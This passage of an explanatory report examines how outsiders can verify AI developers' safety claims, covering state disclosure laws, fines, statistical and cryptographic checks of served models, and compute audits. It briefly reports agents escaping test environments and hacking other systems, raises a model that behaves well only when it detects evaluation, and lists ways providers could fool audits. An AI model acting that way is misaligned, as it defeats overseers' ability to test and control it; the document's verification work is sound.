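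The public also learns little about models that a company uses only internally, because the published summaries are due when a company deploys a model to others. For internal use, the state receives a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. Skipping the assessment might break the company's own framework, which has to describe how it assesses internal use, but the state would have difficulty noticing.

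Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. This requirement is stricter than the practice in METR's four-company pilot, where some redactions went unmentioned. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but California must produce yearly reports of anonymised totals for incidents and whistleblowers' reports, the first due on 1 January 2027.

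### Powers to look inside

Developers comply with the California and New York acts mostly by describing themselves. Both acts penalize false descriptions, but neither requires anyone to check them against the company's records. A lawsuit can make that check possible, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in may produce evidence that no disclosure law required, but the state needed grounds for suspicion before it could sue. An earlier version of New York's bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

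From 2028, Illinois law requires that an auditor have all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat before the experiment, and nobody rechecks a random sample of the auditor's work. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes.

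In the audit Illinois requires, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, so a weak framework could pass. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the report. Officials who ask for access also get it "with redactions", so the auditor may know much more than they do.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The AI Act lets it demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. A draft regulation of March 2026 details these powers, as Uuk (2026) explains in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Under the draft, the Commission could obtain model weights, inspect the systems that run the model, and have any level of access that the company gives its own employees. It could also make the company switch off logging that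 would reveal what the evaluators were testing. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, had to negotiate for access and did not get the kind that employees have.

Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, supported those powers but criticised the draft for not requiring the Commission to publish even a summary of its findings. Without one, the public could be as poorly informed as doctors were in the antidepressant study. Uuk also wanted experts to declare their ties to AI companies, and proposed that they wait 12 months before joining one.

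The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 5 December 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

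Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, all of which would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to change who holds the evidence, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would make developers hire federally licensed auditors.

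### What a $1 million fine is worth

Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, New York's fine would persuade a developer to admit a violation only if the penalty for confessing were no more than the expected fine for staying silent. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine for a first violation is

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and even the smallest of them takes in $100,000 in less than two hours. Confessing to a violation would make financial sense only if the Attorney General settled for a tenth of the maximum fine. The act doesn't guarantee that reduction, though it ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation.

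The fine is smaller still compared with the cost of a delay, since a company at the threshold takes in about $10 million in revenue a week. If honestly reporting a bad test result would delay that much income by a week, the fine might not be enough to deter dishonesty, even if detection were certain. New York originally set the maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's legislators also cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million.

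The calculation leaves out several costs of being caught. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million, so ten violations could cost $28 million, or an expected $2.8 million at a 10% chance of detection. The act does not specify whether a misleading claim repeated in five documents is one violation or five. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's law, but they can still sue under other laws, for example over an injury.

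Damage to a company's reputation could matter far more than the fine. If a listed company is worth $1 trillion, a 0.01% fall in its share price costs shareholders $100 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for a first violation. The risk of such a loss can discourage violations, but it can also make a company less willing to admit one, because a confession would hurt its reputation too.

The estimate also leaves out factors that lower the expected fine. Detection leads to a fine only if the Attorney General sues and wins. If that happens in half of detected cases, the expected fine falls from $100,000 to $50,000.

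The maximum European fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the 3% maximum is €300 million, so a 10% chance of paying it is an expected loss of €30 million. The Commission's power to inspect could also raise the chance of detection.

### Why false statements are riskier than silence

All three state laws forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. They exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company claims to have run a test it never ran, any employee who knew could report the violation.

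The word "misleading" may also cover selective disclosure, so a system card that omits an alarming test could break the law even if every sentence in it is true. But the developer could answer that the test was exploratory. The laws require summaries of assessments conducted under a developer's framework, and the developer decides which tests the framework includes.

Federal securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the main rule against misleading statements, investors cannot sue over a pure omission but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In the court's example, a child who ate a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. Liability is broader for the documents with which a company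 first offers shares to the public. Investors can also sue if those documents omit a material fact that the rules required.

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The statement is more credible there than it would be in a blog post, because a false statement in a filing carries more legal risk. But a claim that something "may" happen "imminently" is hard to prove false, and a company's lawyers have good reason to choose such words. Securities law also protects investors rather than the public, so a hidden test result on biological weapons matters under that law only if the result would have been important to people buying the shares.

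Liability can reduce voluntary disclosure, because each claim a company adds to a system card is one that someone could challenge. A company that publishes only the required summary gives critics less to challenge than one that describes every experiment.

Legislators could require a senior executive at an AI developer to sign a list of every dangerous-capability test run on a model before its release, along with a statement that the list is complete. Leaving out a test would then make the statement false, and an employee who knew about the test would have a clear violation to report. Chief executives of listed American companies have had to make a similar statement since 2002, certifying that, to their knowledge, their financial reports contain no material omissions.

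## Which claims can be checked without the developer's word

A legal penalty gives a developer a reason to tell the truth, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the developer has done so. Outsiders can check some claims themselves, because the evidence is public or they can produce their own. The table lists twelve typical claims and the easiest way to check each one.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it | Cheapest outside check | What stays unverified |
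|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We published the policy before the release" | Dated copies of both pages | Anyone, through web archives | Compare the archived copies | Whether staff followed the policy |
| "The model scores 80% on this public benchmark" | A repeat of the test | Anyone who can use the model | Rerun the test with the published settings | Whether the developer trained on the questions |
| "The model refuses these requests" | Replies to a random sample of the requests | Anyone who can use the model | A few hundred trials | Other requests and later versions |
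| "The served model is the tested one" | The weights behind the tests and the service | The developer | Compare samples of replies, if a reference exists | Rare or targeted substitution |
| "The model is below our biological-weapons threshold" | Results of thorough tests, and the threshold | The developer and its evaluators | An outside evaluator's own test | Abilities that no tester managed to bring out |
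| "Outside experts tested the model before release" | The experts' dated records | The developer and the experts | Ask the experts | What they could not see or publish |
| "We ran all required tests" | A complete test log | The developer | Compare the system card with the framework's list | Unreported runs and results |
| "The weights are secure" | Access records and the results of attempted break-ins | The developer | Hire specialists to attempt a break-in | Weaknesses and thefts that nobody has noticed |
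| "Safety research got 20% of our computing power" | Computing records and a rule for classifying them | The developer, and partly its cloud supplier | An auditor's check of randomly chosen jobs | Whether the work was really safety research |
| "We delayed training by six weeks" | The original plan and dated computing records | The developer | An auditor's check of both | The reason for the delay |
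| "We reported every serious incident" | Internal alerts and victims' records | The developer and the victims | Compare the developer's reports with the victims' | Incidents that nobody noticed or traced |
| "Staff can speak freely about risks" | Contracts, complaints and dismissal records | The developer, and current and former staff | Read former employees' contracts | Fear that leaves no record |

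Outsiders can check claims about published documents and public benchmarks on their own. Most other checks need help from an auditor, a supplier, a former employee or a victim. Developers' publications seldom replace that help. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

### Testing a claimed failure rate

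Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with at most 1% of a defined set of harmful requests. An outsider draws 300 requests at random from the set, sends them to the public model, and finds that it complies with nine.

At a true rate of 1%, the outsider should expect about three. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures in n trials is

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

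If the true failure rate were 1%, nine or more failures in 300 trials would occur only about 0.4% of the time, and less often if the rate were lower, so that result is strong evidence against the claim.

A clean result is weaker evidence in the developer's favour. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the outsider sees no failures, they can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

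An outsider can also fail to detect that the true failure rate is twice what the developer claimed. To keep the chance of accusing an honest developer below 5%, the outsider has to see at least seven failures before rejecting the claim. A model that fails 2% of the time, rather than the claimed 1%, would produce that many in only 39% of such tests.

Testers can also make mistakes. If the person or program marking the replies wrongly counts 2% of refusals as failures, that adds about six false failures, so someone should read every apparent failure. Critics, like developers, can also choose which results to report. If 50 groups each ran this test on a model with a true failure rate of 1%, there would be a 16% chance that at least one group found nine or more failures.

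The result holds only for the requests in the set. The model could fail far more often if an attacker disguised a request, translated it or spread it over a long conversation. The trials also have to be independent. Thirty requests sent ten times each are much less informative than 300 different ones, because a model that fails on a request once will probably fail on it again.

A test result holds only for the version tested. The developer can change the model, its filters or its hidden instructions the next day, so the tester needs to record the date, version and settings. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of public AI services, which would show when a change had made an old result unreliable. They also want legal protection for good-faith safety research, which would help testers who have to send hundreds of harmful requests.

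### Checking which model an API serves

A tester also needs to know which model produced the replies. Software usually reaches a model through an API, a connection to the provider's servers that may return only text. The provider could test one model and serve a cheaper one, or a *quantized* copy, which stores the weights less precisely and costs less to run.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. It needs a trusted copy of the model and works as follows:

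1. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to the API and to the trusted copy, about ten times each, which gives about 250 replies from each source. Gao and colleagues used fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. For pairs of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The tester calculates D, which is the average match between two trusted replies, plus the average match between two API replies, minus twice the average match between one of each.
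4. The tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates D. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

For example, suppose two trusted replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API replies match at 14, and a trusted reply and an API reply match at 10. D is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

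In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It always detected a swap between models from different families, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time. It was much less likely to detect the use of fp16, a mild reduction in precision.

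Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one differed from the published model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would. The test can't show why a service differs. The cause could be quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

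A provider that expects an audit has several ways to defeat it, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, showed:

- It can send only some requests to the cheaper model. The test loses power as the share of substituted replies falls.
- It can recognise benchmark questions or other likely audit prompts and send only those to the real model.
- It can withhold the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, which would allow a stronger test than text alone.
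- It can add a hidden instruction telling the model to give a false name. Even without one, models in the study could usually name their developer but rarely their own size.

Honest providers choose different settings for randomness and repetition, often without documenting them, so a test that ignores these settings may wrongly accuse them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the claimed model's weights to measure how surprising each reply is, adjusts for settings that shift all the replies together, and counts the replies that still look very unusual.

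Their method needs 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in API charges, and wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao's test, adapted and recalibrated to allow for the same differences among honest services, never reached that detection rate. The closest substitute was the previous release of the same model. When replies were long and that release answered 10% of requests, the new method detected it 69% of the time if an outside provider served it, but almost never if the model developer's own platform did. The new method also usually flagged a service that openly added its own instructions to every request.

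Both tests are hardest to use on the companies that make the boldest safety claims, because outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. Gao's method can compare an API's current replies with its earlier ones, which shows whether the service has changed but not whether it was ever the tested model. An outside evaluator could check that by keeping replies from its pre-release tests and comparing them with the public service's replies later. The evaluator would need the developer's permission, since agreements such as OpenAI's in 2025 treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

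### Proving a score while hiding the weights

If the developer cooperates, an evaluator could combine two cryptographic tools to get much stronger evidence than a statistical test can give. A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint of the weights. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, and a suitably designed one reveals nothing about the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone confirm that a statement is true without learning the secret information behind it.

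A developer and an evaluator could combine them like this:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The evaluator then chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot pick weights to suit them.
3. The developer runs the model and returns each answer with a proof that the weights behind the fingerprint produced it.
4. The evaluator checks the proofs, marks the answers, and publishes the score next to the fingerprint.
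5. After release, customers can ask for proofs that their own replies come from weights with the same fingerprint.

The proof in the third step turns the model's calculation into equations between polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the developer changed any step of the calculation, the polynomials would no longer fit the equations, and a check at a random point would almost certainly reveal this. In a proof system that Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, a false statement has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of surviving a round of checks. A zero-knowledge system also hides the weights by masking the values it reveals with random numbers.

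Another way to do this is to use a chip with a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions. The chip fingerprints the weights and the software and runs the test. It then signs the score with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and anyone can check the signature.

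This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and it can hide the questions from the developer, who would otherwise see them when running the model. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the software, and the developer may have physical control of the machine. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false scores. Cai and colleagues consider such hardware promising, but point out that it works only if providers adopt it.

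### The largest models and the cost

Cryptographic proofs for large models came to require far less computation in 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the weights. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

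Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, or about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that computing the fingerprint took 39 minutes and that one fingerprint covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

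Solberg's Sable covers more of each reply but does not hide the weights. It suits models whose weights are already public, since an outsider could reconstruct a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) attempts the hardest version, which is to hide the weights and prove replies from a commercial service without changing how the service runs the model.

| System | Largest model | Reported cost | Hides weights | What a proof covers |
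|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | About 72 times ordinary use, or 94 times under the heaviest load | Yes | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary use; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No | A whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters for the main result; partial results up to 30 billion | 450 seconds of chip time for the main result | Intended, but part of the security argument is unfinished | A reply from an unmodified service |

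According to Solberg, who built a competing system, FlashProve proves only one token of a reply by default. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. The default is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer can be a single letter. Proving a test of 1,000 such questions, each 1,024 tokens long, would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The default is much less suitable for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering, or for an agent that works for hours.

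FlashProve and Sable also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so they prove the output of a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. These differences may be small enough for a benchmark, but a developer that made safety claims about the original would have to repeat its safety tests on the whole-number version or serve the original without proofs.

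The proof software could contain errors. Anthropic used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step, to prove that FlashProve's design is secure, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

A faster approach is to check only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all intermediate results and then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the provider has to reveal the weights on the path, and one path covers only a small part of the calculation.

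A provider could also keep costs down by proving only some of its replies. It would publish a fingerprint of each day's log, and customers could check that the log included their own replies. An auditor would then pick 300 entries at random and demand proofs. If another model had written 1% of the replies, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, by the same arithmetic as in the failure-rate test. At Sable's price, proofs for 300 replies of 4,096 tokens would cost about $19. The provider could not prepare for the audit by serving the right model only to suspected testers, because it would not know which replies the auditor would choose.

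### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a model scored 40% on a test is no evidence that the test was any good. The developer could validly prove a low score that came from a single attempt with a poor harness.

The developer may also have run the test before. Suppose it trains five versions of a model, tests them all privately, and publishes a fingerprint only for the one that looks safest. Every proof about that version will be valid. Retesting it on new questions would correct for a lucky score, and requiring developers to register fingerprints before testing would make this kind of selection harder. Neither measure would reveal the other four versions if the developer never registered them.

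A proof from the day of the test also does not show which model customers get later. The replies customers receive would need their own proofs, tied to the same fingerprint. If Google had published a fingerprint for Gemini 3 Pro, it could have settled the dispute over Deep Think by proving that Deep Think ran on those weights. If it had not offered that proof, outsiders would have noticed. The proofs would also have to cover any hidden instructions and filters, because those can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

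Even proof that the tested and served models are identical would not rule out the kind of deception Volkswagen practised. Its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. A model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation would likewise have the same fingerprint in testing and in service.

Constantin reports that Anthropic suggests evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they test is the one customers use, and regulators could use it to check that a company's chips are serving approved models. Such proofs work well for checking which model is running, but evidence that an approved model is safe has to come from the tests behind the approval.

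### Checking training and computing power

Proofs about training are much less advanced. A developer might want to prove that it trained a model on certain data, or that it left out data about dangerous pathogens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge system for training and tests it on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving the steps it covers for a 512-token sample took 16 to 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters.

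At 131 seconds per sample, proving every step of a training run on 10 trillion tokens would take one such machine about 80,000 years. A realistic scheme would therefore use spot checks. The developer would save the model at regular intervals and publish a fingerprint of each saved version and of the data used between saves. A verifier would choose a few intervals at random, and the developer would prove the training steps in those intervals or let a trusted machine repeat them. Spot checks could expose a false account of a declared run, but they could not detect a run that the developer never declared.

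Records of computing power are more useful for detecting undeclared runs. Suppose an auditor knows that a company has 100,000 chips, which can supply 16.8 million chip-hours a week. If the company's records account for 90% of these, the other 1.68 million could be idle time, failed jobs or hidden work. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the missing hours amount to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The company would need about 41 such weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the state laws start to apply.

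An auditor can put an upper limit on hidden training without finding it. Electricity bills and cloud suppliers' invoices, which don't come from the developer, would help confirm the number of chips. Proofs that certain chips were busy serving an approved model would reduce the chip hours left unexplained. The limit applies only to chips the auditor knows about, so a developer could evade it by renting more under another name.

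Computing records are less useful for checking the claim that safety research received 20% of the total. They can show who ran a job, when and on how many chips, but someone still has to decide whether training a more obedient model counts as safety research or product development. An auditor could agree on a rule with the company in advance, apply it to a random sample of jobs and publish the rule with the result, so that outsiders who disagreed with the rule would at least know what the percentage meant.

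### Claims that no technical check can settle

Some claims concern things that leave no reliable trace. Copying model weights leaves the originals unchanged, so a matching fingerprint is no evidence that nobody has stolen them. If specialists try to break in and fail, that shows only that they could not get in with the methods they tried. Technical checks also cannot verify claims about motives, such as Anthropic's reasons for delaying pretraining.

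The hardest claim to check is that the developer left nothing out. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular test took place and gave a particular result. Showing that no other test took place is harder, because the system can only check information that someone has put into it. The same problem affects claims that a company reported every incident, disclosed every version of a model or gave an auditor every relevant document.

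Technical measures can still make it harder for a developer to omit test runs. The developer could set its testing software to log every run automatically, and publish a new fingerprint of the log each day. If anyone later deleted or backdated an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprints already published. An auditor could compare the log with the computing records and ask about any large job that had no entry.

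Computing records would work best for checking tests that use a lot of computing power. A dangerous-capability test may need only a few hundred questions, which a single machine can run in minutes, so it would hardly show up in the records. An employee who wanted to hide a bad result could run the test on a machine that did not log its use. Outsiders would probably learn of it only if a colleague reported it.
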